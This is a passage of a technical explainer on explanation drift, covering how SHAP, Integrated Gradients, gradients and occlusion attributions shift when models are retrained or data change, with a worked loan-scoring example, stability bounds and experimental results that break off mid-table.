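# Explanation Drift: How Feature Attributions Change When Models Are Updated, Fine-Tuned or Applied to New Data

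## What an attribution is and what can make it change

Explanation drift is any change in a machine-learning model's feature attributions over time or between versions of the model. A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to one of the model's outputs. Data scientists use attributions to debug models, and firms use them to tell people why an automated decision went against them. Each attribution describes one version of a model, on one input, under one set of choices about how to compute it, so it may no longer hold after a firm updates the model.

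*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for a refusal. The applicant finds a way to earn more and applies again, but the lender has updated its model in the meantime. The credit score is now the main obstacle, so the higher salary helps less than the applicant had reason to expect. The first explanation may still have been correct about the old model.

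### How attributions are computed

The input gradient takes the least compute of any attribution method. For a model f and an input x, the score of feature i is the slope of the output with respect to that feature, φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used these slopes to draw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter for a given class. But a slope only describes how the output responds to small changes around the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The slope at x = 2 is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

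Their own method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′, a single reference input that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, for instance). It adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores then sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on them. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the others take values from background data, a collection of reference inputs. With d features in all,

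φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. In words: put the features in a random order, switch them one by one from background values to actual values, note how far the output moves when feature i's turn comes, and average over all orders. The scores sum to f(x) minus the average output on the background data. A single baseline is the special case in which the background holds one input, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so for most models the software samples instead of computing the sum exactly.

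Defining v(S) also requires choosing which values the absent features can take. They can take background values regardless of the present features' values, or only values that plausibly occur with them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which real features rarely are.

Occlusion removes one feature and measures the drop in the output: φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to its baseline value). Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced it for image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covering one patch of the image at a time and recording the output. Occlusion scores need not sum to any particular value. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, while Integrated Gradients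 and Shapley values give each one half. LIME, another common method, fits a simple linear model to f's outputs on perturbed copies of the input and uses its coefficients as the scores.

### Four causes of drift

A new model, new inputs, new background data and randomness in the explainer can each change an attribution, as a linear model illustrates. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley formula simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − the background mean of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight.

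Suppose a lender scores risk as f = 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ measures how far an applicant's income falls short and x₂ measures how poor their credit record is. The lender refuses anyone who scores 5 or more. The average applicant in the background data has values (1, 1) and scores 3. An applicant with values (2, 2) scores 6, and the Shapley values are (2, 1). This means that, compared with the average applicant, income added two points to the risk score and the credit record added one.

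| What changed | Model | Background means | Input | Output | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 6 | (2, 1) |
| The model | x₁ + 2x₂ | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 6 | (1, 2) |
| The background data | 2x₁ + x₂ | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 6 | (0, 1) |
| The input | 2x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | 6 | (0, 3) |

Integrated Gradients and occlusion give the same numbers as SHAP in every row if the baseline is the background means. The input gradient uses no background, and it stays at (2, 1) unless the model changes.

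**The model.** When the weights swap, the applicant's score stays at 6 but the two features' attributions swap too. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) defines the delta attribution as the new version's attribution minus the old version's for the same input, which here is (−1, +1). This change reflects a real difference between the models that matters to the applicant. Under the old model, lowering x₁ from 2 to 1 would have cut the score to 4 and secured the loan. Under the new one, it cuts the score only to 5, and the lender still refuses. Behaviour change means a measured change in outputs on a stated set of inputs, so whether the model's behaviour changed depends on which inputs are tested. The two models give the same score to every applicant with x₁ = x₂ and different scores to everyone else.

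**The background data.** In this case the reference population changes, while the model and the application stay the same. The population's average income shortfall is now larger, so this applicant's income is ordinary and adds nothing. Both (2, 1) and (0, 1) are correct, because they compare the applicant with different populations. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows the same effect with a model that only adds up its inputs. Against a background of zeros, each feature's score equals its value. Against 100 points drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, every score falls by about 5.

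**The inputs.** Different applicants get different attributions. When the population of applicants changes and the model stays fixed, the distribution of attributions can also change, which is called explanation shift. In a linear model, a feature's average attribution over the new population is its weight times the difference between its mean in that population and its mean in the background data. If a team updates the background data to match the new applicants, every such average returns to zero, which hides the shift in the averages.

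**Randomness in the explainer.** Software that samples its background data can return different scores on every run, even when nothing else changes. If each feature in the lender's population has a standard deviation of 1 and the explainer draws 100 background applicants at random, the score for x₁ has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2 and the score for x₂ has one of 0.1. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger samples give steadier scores and rankings. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues show a refused loan applicant whose top three features in one run are entirely different from the top three in another, although the trained model is the same. Training also involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights. Seed variation is the differences between attributions that arise from random choices in either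 training or the explainer. Hwang and colleagues separate these two sources by giving each its own random seed and varying one at a time.

In practice, the causes tend to occur together. A lender that retrains on this year's data may well draw its background from the same data. If the weights swap and the background mean moves to (2, 1) at the same time, the applicant's attribution goes from (2, 1) to (0, 2). The model's share of the drop in x₁ then depends on which change comes first. It is half if the model changes first and none if the background does. Holding everything but the model fixed seems cleaner because it avoids this ambiguity. Hemmat and Fatemi do this by using the same baseline for both versions and explaining the score of the same class in both. Sarpong and Commey argue for it as a general rule when comparing explanations.

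### Updates to the model and shifts in the data

The lender could have produced its new model by retraining or fine-tuning. Retraining means training a new version from scratch, usually on newer data. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the existing model from its current parameters. The difference matters for drift because retraining normally involves new random choices as well as new data. For this reason, Meyer and colleagues gave their retrained networks the same random starting weights as the originals.

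In the data, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while their relation to the target stays the same. For example, more people with irregular incomes may apply for loans, but people with a given income and credit record repay at the same rate as before. Concept drift is a change in that relation, as when a recession makes a poor credit record a stronger sign of default. Usage varies, and *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) counts any dependence of the data on time as drift, which includes both.

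An attribution depends on the model, the input and the background data, not on whether the applicant repaid. So if concept drift doesn't change the inputs, a fixed model's attributions stay the same even as the model goes out of date.

### Measuring drift

Most of the measures in use come from a related problem, in which two methods explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement. Twenty-one named a difference in the set of top features, 19 a difference in sign and 18 a difference in order. Almost none cared about the raw values, because different methods put their scores on different scales. This is less of a problem when one method explains two versions of a model, but the same measures are still used.

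- **Rank correlation** compares the order of the features in the two attributions. Spearman's version runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for a reversed one. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, computes 1 minus this correlation between successive passes through the training data and calls the result explanation drift, a narrower sense of the term.
- **Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-scoring features that the two attributions have in common. Krishna and colleagues divide the number of shared features by k. Hemmat and Fatemi use Jaccard overlap, which divides by the number of distinct features in either list, so two top-ten lists with eight features in common score 0.8 by one formula and 0.67 by the other.
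- **Sign agreement** is the share of the top k features that appear in both lists with the same sign. By the formula in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), a feature that drops out of the top k counts as a disagreement even if its sign never changed.
- **Jensen-Shannon divergence** treats the absolute scores as shares of a total. If p and q are the two lists of shares and m is their average, it equals ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ). It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for attributions with no feature in common, and it ignores signs.

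How to interpret these figures depends on the number of features. The Wine dataset that Hemmat and Fatemi use has 13 features, so any two top-ten lists share at least seven, and the lowest possible Jaccard overlap is 0.54. Rank measures also do not detect when an attribution spreads over more features but keeps its order, so *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracks the share of the total attribution in the top five features.

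The measures disagree badly on the lender's example. Swapping the weights changes the attribution from (2, 1) to (1, 2). The rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, but the shares move from (⅔, ⅓) to (⅓, ⅔), which gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.08. Changing the background changes the attribution from (2, 1) to (0, 1). The rank correlation is again −1, but the divergence is 0.46. Rank correlation therefore does not distinguish the two cases, and the divergence is more than five times as high for a change of reference population as for a change of model that would lead to the applicant being refused a loan. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only two features, but any measure of drift gives the size of a change in one respect and no information about its cause.

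### Stability and fidelity

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the model changes. Meyer and colleagues use "stability" only in this sense and use "robustness" when the model is fixed and something else varies, though they note that the literature uses these terms inconsistently. Fidelity is how well an explanation identifies the features that the model's output depends on. Researchers test it by altering those features and observing how the output changes.

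An explainer can be stable without being faithful to the model, so its fidelity needs checking too. In the lender's example, both attributions have perfect fidelity because moving x₁ back to its average lowers the old model's score by 2 and the new model's by 1, exactly as the attributions imply. They differ because the models differ. An explainer that still returned (2, 1) after the update would be perfectly stable but wrong. Some real methods come close to this. Sarpong and Commey recount a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method for image networks, produces much the same maps after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

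There are therefore two questions to answer about explanation drift. The first is whether drift signals a change in the model's behaviour. If attributions change after an update, researchers must also measure the outputs to know whether the model now treats people differently. Even if attributions stay the same, researchers still have to show that nothing important changed. The second question is whether explanations carry over between versions. The applicant who earned more was relying on an old attribution. Others rely on a counterfactual explanation, which states what input changes would have altered the decision, or on a certificate, which proves that an explanation stays within stated limits for every model or input in a stated set. In each case, researchers can test whether what held for the old version also holds for the new one.

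## What mathematics says about attribution change between two versions

A few short proofs partly establish what a changed attribution implies about a model's outputs. The implications differ for Shapley values and gradients.

### What the changes add up to

Shapley values sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output minus its background average, a property that Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call efficiency. Writing the equation for an old version A and a new version B with the same background, and subtracting one from the other, gives

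Σ Δφᵢ = [f_B(x) − f_A(x)] − [E f_B(X) − E f_A(X)]

The delta attributions therefore sum to the change in the output at x minus the change in the average output. If an update raises one applicant's risk score by 3 and the average score by 1, that applicant's deltas sum to 2.

Adding the same amount to every output leaves Shapley values unchanged. Suppose the lender's new model adds 1 to every risk score and the lender still refuses anyone who scores 5 or more. Neither the individual Shapley values nor their sum changes, because every v(S) rises by 1 and the formula uses only differences between them. Yet the lender now also refuses everyone who used to score between 4 and 5. Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are also unchanged, since they depend only on slopes or differences. Comparing the two models' outputs would reveal the change immediately, which is a good reason not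 to monitor attributions alone.

A sum of zero can also hide large changes that cancel. When the lender's weights swap, the applicant's score stays at 6 and the average stays at 3, so the deltas, −1 and +1, must sum to zero. If all the weights were a hundred times larger, the deltas would be −100 and +100, and their sum would still be zero.

Integrated Gradients obeys the same identity, with the output at the baseline in place of the average output. Occlusion has no such identity, so Hemmat and Fatemi, who use it, don't expect their "Delta Conservation Error" to be zero. This error is the average gap between the sum of the deltas and the change in output at x. It can also be nonzero because their formula has no term for the change at the baseline. For example, adding 1 to every risk score produces an error of 1 under any of these methods, even though nothing is wrong with the attributions.

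Every delta can also be zero when the model has changed in a way that matters. Let the old model be (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the new one x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give (½, ½) for both versions. But lowering x₁ to 0 reduces the old output from 1 to ½ and the new one from 1 to 0. Occlusion scores do reflect this difference, changing from (½, ½) to (1, 1).

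### A bound for Shapley values

Suppose the two versions' outputs differ by at most ε on every input that the explainer evaluates. Then no Shapley value can move by more than 2ε:

1. v(S) is an average of outputs on those inputs, so it changes by at most ε for any set S.
2. Feature i's contribution to a set is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Each of the two terms changes by at most ε, so the contribution changes by at most 2ε.
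3. φᵢ is a weighted average of these contributions with weights that sum to 1, so it also changes by at most 2ε.

One feature's score can move by the full 2ε if the update adds ε to the output whenever the feature has its actual value and subtracts ε whenever it has a background value.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a more general result. They show that the Euclidean length of the change in the whole attribution is at most 2√d × ε for d features. This bound covers both occlusion and Shapley values, but LIME needs a separate bound that depends on its settings. They conclude that attributions should stay similar after a minimal change such as accurate quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision.

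The bound directly limits how far scores move, but only indirectly limits how their ranking changes. Two features whose scores are more than 4ε apart can't swap ranks. For example, if income scores 2 and the credit record scores 1, income stays ahead when ε = 0.1. But if a model has twenty features with scores within a few hundredths of each other, the same ε allows their order to change completely. Two versions can therefore behave almost identically even when the rank correlation between their attributions is low.

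If a Shapley value changes by δ between two versions, their outputs must differ by at least δ/2 on some input that the explainer evaluated. Drift in exact Shapley values, with the background held fixed, therefore always reflects a real difference between the models. The same holds for sampled Shapley values if the explainer uses the same feature orders and background rows for both versions. If it makes fresh draws for each version, seed variation also contributes and can produce drift by itself.

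### Inputs that no real applicant has

In the lender's example each Shapley value moves by 1, so the outputs must differ by at least ½ somewhere. They differ at (2, 1), where the old model gives 5 and the new one 4, and at (1, 2), where the scores are reversed. The outputs are the same at the applicant's values (2, 2) and at the average (1, 1). The explainer made the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) by combining the applicant's income with the average credit record, and vice versa. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) objects to this method because, unless the features are independent, it produces inputs that lie off the data manifold, the region that real data occupy.

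Suppose that in the lender's population x₁ always equals x₂, so that a poor income always comes with an equally poor credit record. The two models then give the same output for every real applicant, so no test on real cases could find a change in behaviour, even though the attribution changes from (2, 1) to (1, 2).

Lin and colleagues built a case like this with synthetic data. Two logistic regression models had weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1), and the first two features were exact copies of each other. The two models' standard Shapley values could differ a lot. The difference was close to zero with the conditional version of v(S), which fills in missing features only with values that occur alongside the present ones. This advantage shrank as the two features became less correlated and the models began to disagree on real data.

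Attributions can change even when two models disagree on very little of the data. Taufiq and colleagues took a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, where the two features have a correlation of 0.85. They added 5x₂ to the output only outside a region chosen to hold 99.9% of the data. Both models had a test error of zero. Standard Shapley values ranked x₁ first on all 500 points examined for the original model, but ranked x₂ first on more than half of them for the altered model. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that if two models are close only on a region that real data sometimes fall outside, the change in v(S) can exceed any fixed multiple of the models' difference on that region.

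A bound is still possible if one knows how often spliced inputs fall outside the realistic region. Suppose two classifiers' probabilities agree to within 0.01 on realistic inputs but can differ by as much as 1 on unrealistic ones, and one spliced input in ten is unrealistic. Under Lin and colleagues' weighting, v(S) can then change by up to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, and a Shapley value by up to about 0.22. If every spliced input were realistic, the limit for a Shapley value would be 0.02.

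The conditional version avoids the problem but can attribute importance to features the model doesn't use. In the experiment by Taufiq and colleagues, it ranked x₂ first on more than 30% of points for the original model, which doesn't use x₂, because x₂ is correlated with x₁. Since it depends on such correlations, it can also drift when the data change and the model doesn't. Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise, ManifoldShap, which uses the standard method but discards inputs outside a chosen region. It ranked x₂ first on 4% of points for the original model and about 10% for the altered one.

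Drift that comes from spliced inputs is a false alarm if a team only wants to know whether the update treats current applicants differently. The applicant in the lender's example has reason to disagree, because raising their income to the average takes them to (1, 2), a spliced input where only the old model would approve them. People who act on an explanation may well end up where the lender has no data, and in that case they need to know how the model behaves off the manifold.

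### Why gradients have no such bound

Two functions can be close everywhere and still have very different slopes. To see how bad this can get, take any differentiable model and add

g(x) = ε sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε²)

with ε = 0.01. The output changes by at most 0.01 at any input. At the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0) it doesn't change at all, since g is zero there. The slopes of g are

∂g/∂x₁ = (1/ε) cos((x₁ − x₂)/ε²)

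and the same with a minus sign for x₂. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ equals x₂, so the cosine is 1 all the way and the slopes are +100 and −100. Each feature moves a distance of 1, so the Integrated Gradients scores change by +100 and −100. The Shapley values with the same baseline move by about 0.003 each, in opposite directions.

Halving ε halves the largest change in output but doubles the change in Integrated Gradients, so no multiple of the output change can bound the change in attributions. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value nevertheless have a common origin. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) identifies Integrated Gradients as a generalization of Aumann-Shapley, a cost-sharing method that extends the Shapley value to continuous quantities.

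No ordinary training run would produce this wave, which goes through about 1,600 cycles between 0 and 1, but a milder version is common. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). If an update to the model max(0, x − θ) moves θ from 1.01 to 0.99, the output changes by at most 0.02 anywhere, but the slope at x = 1 jumps from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 moves only from 0 to 0.01 at that point, because it averages the slope over the whole line from 0 to 1.

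If the two versions' slopes for feature i differ by at most η along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the feature's Integrated Gradients score changes by at most η times the distance between its baseline and actual values. Establishing this bound requires comparing the slopes themselves, because testing outputs alone doesn't show how much the slopes differ.

Slopes can change even when the predicted probabilities don't. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If an update to a loan classifier adds 5x₁ to both the "repay" and "default" logits, every applicant's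 probabilities stay the same, but the slope of each logit with respect to x₁ rises by 5. Much of the work on saliency maps uses logits. Shapley values have the same problem if they explain a logit, because the 2ε bound then applies to logits, not probabilities. Explaining the probability, or the difference between two logits, removes this source of drift.

These results bear on proposals to grade explainers by stability, such as the one Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) make in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* They want explanations to stay stable across updates that change predictive behaviour only a little. Their index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the expected distance between explanations before and after a small change. Exact Shapley values with a fixed background meet the requirement, provided that "behaviour" includes the outputs on spliced inputs, but Integrated Gradients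 doesn't. Their formal axiom is weaker than this stated aim. It requires only that the index approach 1 as Δ approaches 0, which is true by construction for any explainer. It doesn't require Δ to be small when the update is small, so that has to be proved separately.

### A change of preprocessing

Everything above assumes that the two versions receive the same input values. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of changing how the data is encoded. They trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0.

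The second network needs no retraining, only new biases in its first layer. A neuron in that layer computes wᵀx + b, where w is its weights and b its bias. If the input becomes x + m for a constant m, changing the bias to b − wᵀm keeps the result the same. The weights don't change, and every later layer receives the same values, so the two networks give identical outputs for corresponding images.

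Input gradients were also identical. But gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, gave different maps for the two networks. So did Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. When the baseline was a black image in both encodings, Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both networks. The maps differed again when Kindermans and colleagues added a chequerboard image to every input instead of a single number, because a uniform image of the lowest pixel value no longer corresponded to the old black image.

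The lender could run into the same problem. Suppose a new data system adds 3 to every recorded income shortfall, and an engineer changes the model to 2x₁ + x₂ − 6 to compensate. The applicant's values are now (5, 2) and the score is still 6. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients goes from (4, 2) to (10, 2). With the background means as the baseline, it stays at (2, 1), because the mean income shortfall has also gone up by 3. Using "the same baseline" for both versions therefore has to mean using the same reference case, even if its numbers change. By contrast, recording income in thousands multiplies its input gradient by a thousand but does not change Integrated Gradients if the baseline is converted too.

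### From changed data to changed gradients

None of this helps predict how different the next version will be. Meyer and colleagues study how far input gradients can move when a team fine-tunes a model on a slightly different dataset. They show that the distance between the datasets bounds the change in parameters, which bounds the change in gradients.

To measure the distance, they pair every row of the old dataset with a row of the new one, and choose the pairing with the smallest total distance:

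d(D₁, D₂) = min Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖₂

Their proof averages over rows instead of summing, which gives a smaller bound that doesn't grow just because the dataset does. The definition also compares only inputs, which is a bigger problem. If concept drift changes the labels but not the inputs, the distance is zero, although training on the new labels could produce a very different model. The proof bounds the change in loss by the distance between paired data points, so it holds only if paired points have the same label or the distance also counts labels.

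Their Theorem 1 covers the parameters, θ₁ before fine-tuning and θ₂ after:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖₂ ≤ √(L × d(D₁, D₂)/γ) + C

L is the Lipschitz constant of the old model, which limits how fast its loss can change with the inputs. γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty of γ‖θ‖² that training adds to the loss to keep the parameters small. The theorem assumes that the loss is locally quadratic (shaped like a bowl around its minimum), that the loss with this penalty has a unique minimum for each dataset, and that training finds it.

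The proof uses the fact that moving the data by a distance d raises the old model's loss by at most L × d. If we ignore any difference between the lowest achievable losses on the two datasets, θ₁'s loss on the new data is then at most L × d above the minimum. Weight decay ensures that the loss exceeds its minimum by at least γ times the squared distance from the minimizer, θ₂. So γ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² can't exceed L × d, and dividing by γ and taking the square root gives the main term.

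C accounts for the difference between the two lowest losses, and equals the square root of the ratio of that difference to γ. Meyer and colleagues expect C to be small in practice, but with γ = 0.001, a difference of just 0.001 between the losses makes C equal to 1. The claim about the sides of the bowl also requires that the loss without the penalty does not curve downwards at θ₂. The proof infers this from θ₂ being optimal, but θ₂ is optimal for the loss with the penalty, so this looks to me like an extra assumption.

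Lemma 1 goes from parameters to gradients:

E‖∇ₓf(x; θ₁) − ∇ₓf(x; θ₂)‖₂ ≤ K × ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖₂

K, the "gradient-parameter Lipschitz constant", is the rate at which input gradients change as the parameters change, averaged over inputs and over all the models on the straight line between θ₁ and θ₂. The lemma follows from adding up the gradient's changes along that line. Because both sides are averages over inputs, the lemma doesn't guarantee a small change for any particular applicant. The average change can be 0.1 if the gradient changes by 1 for one applicant in ten and doesn't change for the other nine.

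K is hard to analyse for networks in general, so Theorem 2 bounds it for a network with one hidden layer and inputs that follow independent standard normal distributions:

K ≤ E‖θ‖₂ + β × E[P(θ)]

The averages run over the same line of models. β is the maximum curvature of the activation function. P(θ) is the path norm, which is found by multiplying the two weights on each route from an input to the output, squaring the products, adding them up and taking the square root. The theorem requires an activation function with well-defined second derivatives, such as softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU. ReLU doesn't qualify because its slope jumps at zero, as in the example of max(0, x − θ).

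Together, the results suggest that gradients will be more stable if the data shift is small, the old model is not very sensitive to its inputs, weight decay is strong and the activation function is smooth. Meyer and colleagues' experiments agree with the predictions about weight decay and smoothness.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their weights can move the parameters a long way, but the network still computes the same function and has the same gradients. Ordinary networks therefore don't have a unique minimum, so the theorem's assumption is an idealization. That assumption is more plausible for fine-tuning, which tends to stay near θ₁, than for retraining.

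The bounds are also not numerically tight, and Meyer and colleagues don't intend them to be. Suppose L = 1, d = 0.01, γ = 0.001 and C = 0. The parameters can then move by up to 3.2. If the parameters have a norm of 5, the path norm is 2 and β is 5, then K is at most 15 and the average gradient can change by up to 47. The slopes in the lender's model are 2 and 1, so a limit of 47 is too loose to rule out any change of interest. Proofs that cover every parameter setting within a stated interval can give usable limits for a specific model, but someone has to choose the interval.

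The advice to use more weight decay also needs care, because weight decay shrinks the weights and, with them, the gradients. If both versions' gradients halve, the distance between them also halves, but the features' order and relative shares are no more stable than before. Shrinking every weight to zero would make the gradients perfectly stable, but the network would be useless.

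## Experiments that retrain or reconfigure a model

The proven bounds are too loose to predict how far attributions will move after an ordinary update, so researchers have measured the movement instead. Attributions vary a lot even when nothing meaningful has changed, so these measurements are hard to interpret without knowing the size of that variation.

### Variation from the explainer

Hwang and colleagues use separate seeds for training and for the explainer. They use the explainer's seed to choose 100 training rows as background data, the same number as in the official SHAP tutorials. They fix one seed, run the pipeline with five values of the other, and compare all ten pairs of explanations for each person in the test set.

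They used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people from a US census survey, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). They trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which adds up the predictions of many small trees), a standard neural network and FT-Transformer (a transformer for tabular data) on each dataset.

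With the trained model fixed, FT-Transformer's top three features differed between two runs in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. No other model did worse with the same random sampling. On German Credit and Diabetes, the changes were mostly near the bottom of the list, and the leading feature stayed first in about 96% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons, and it changed at least once in five runs for about two thirds of borrowers.

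Hwang and colleagues judge whether such figures are large by comparing them with random models of disagreement. For rankings they use the Mallows model, which perturbs a shared ordering of the features. A ranking's probability is multiplied by a factor q for every pair of features in reversed order. They compute the average distance between two such rankings for q = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and use the lowest average as the threshold. On German Credit the threshold is a Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard overlap) of 0.298.

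Any change in the top three features exceeds the threshold, because two lists that differ in a single feature share two of their four distinct features, a distance of 0.5. Two rankings from the Mallows model with q = 0.3 would have different top threes about 57% of the time. The rate of 49% is therefore no worse than the random baseline, though it is still a problem for a borrower who wants to know the main reasons for a decision. Hwang and colleagues describe the baselines as yardsticks, not statistical tests.

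For magnitudes, they measure the Euclidean distance between two attributions. The baseline here divides a fixed total T = 0.4 at random among d features, and gives an average share ρ of it to the r most important ones. The expected squared distance between two such draws is

2T²/(κ + 1) × [1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)]

where a higher κ makes the draws more alike. By this measure almost nothing exceeded the threshold: the rate rounds to 0% for every dataset and model. But the lowest threshold for Give Me Some Credit comes to about 0.125, and explanations with 100 background rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations with the full training data. A change would have to be more than ten times the usual size to register, so part of the contrast between 0% and 49% comes from how lenient the threshold is.

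The rest comes from features with similar scores. An example is the refused applicant from German Credit whose top three features changed completely between two runs, and who had a predicted 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, this applicant's median scores for savings, checking account, credit amount and credit history were 0.055, 0.050, 0.042 and 0.038. The score for credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, which moved it between first and sixth place. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This is an extreme case, since the median applicant in that dataset has three features that rank in the top three in at least four runs.

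A larger background makes repeated runs agree more often. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of explanations whose top three features changed fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. Replacing the rows with K-Means cluster centres, a common shortcut, makes the runs agree much better, but their explanations may differ from the one computed with the full background. For the decision tree on the same data, the top three differed from the full-background explanation in 89% of cases with K-Means, compared with 6% with random rows. It is simpler for a team comparing two versions of a model to draw the background rows once and use them for both.

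### Variation from training

Fixing the background doesn't remove the randomness in training. Hwang and colleagues found that changing the training seed generally made explanations disagree more than changing the background draw did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. This makes sense if training runs on a small dataset produce more varied models. On German Credit, the effects of training and background draws aren't fully separated, because the explainer also samples 1,024 of the 65,536 possible feature sets and neither seed controls that choice.

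Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found a much larger role for training. They ranked features by their average absolute SHAP value over many inputs, and counted a pair of features as unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked the two in the opposite order to the majority. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features (435 pairs), 87% of the pairs were unstable across 20 neural networks trained with different seeds. With one network and 20 different backgrounds, only 11% were unstable when each background had 50 rows, and only 4% when each had 200. The dataset has only 569 rows, so the result fits the pattern for small datasets. Averaging over inputs should also cancel some of the explainer's noise, all of which remains in an individual applicant's explanation.

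Correlated features are the main reason feature rankings change between training runs. If two features carry almost the same information, the model from one run may rely on the first and the model from the next run on the second. No ranking of all the features can then both match each model and stay the same across models. This is the impossibility in the paper's title. In the cancer data, a tumour's perimeter and area measure nearly the same thing, and one mattered more in 60% of the networks while the other mattered more in 40%.

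Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 68% of them. Datasets with more features are more likely to meet this criterion because they contain more pairs. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. In a simulated lender with five correlated income features, 43% of refused applicants got a different top reason depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation. The simulation was designed to make salary, bonus and other income nearly interchangeable. The same procedure found no unstable pairs in real data from the lender Lending Club. Some features in that data were also correlated, but one feature in each pair was clearly more important (age contributed three times as much as length of credit history).

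### Retraining on shifted data

Meyer and colleagues tested their theory on networks with five layers of 50 neurons, which they trained on three tabular datasets: WHO (2,928 records of countries' life expectancy, 18 features), HELOC (9,871 loan applications, 23 features) and Adult (32,561 people's incomes, 6 features). To shift the data, they added Gaussian noise to the training inputs. For WHO, they also compared a model trained on data from before 2012 with one trained on the full dataset, which is a mild shift because the full dataset includes the older data.

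Starting the old and new networks from the same random weights, as they did for retraining, removes one large source of seed variation. The explanations still changed. These are the results for the top five features on HELOC, after retraining with noise of standard deviation 0.1:

| Method | Signed-set agreement | Sign agreement | Consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient (saliency) | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
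| LIME | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

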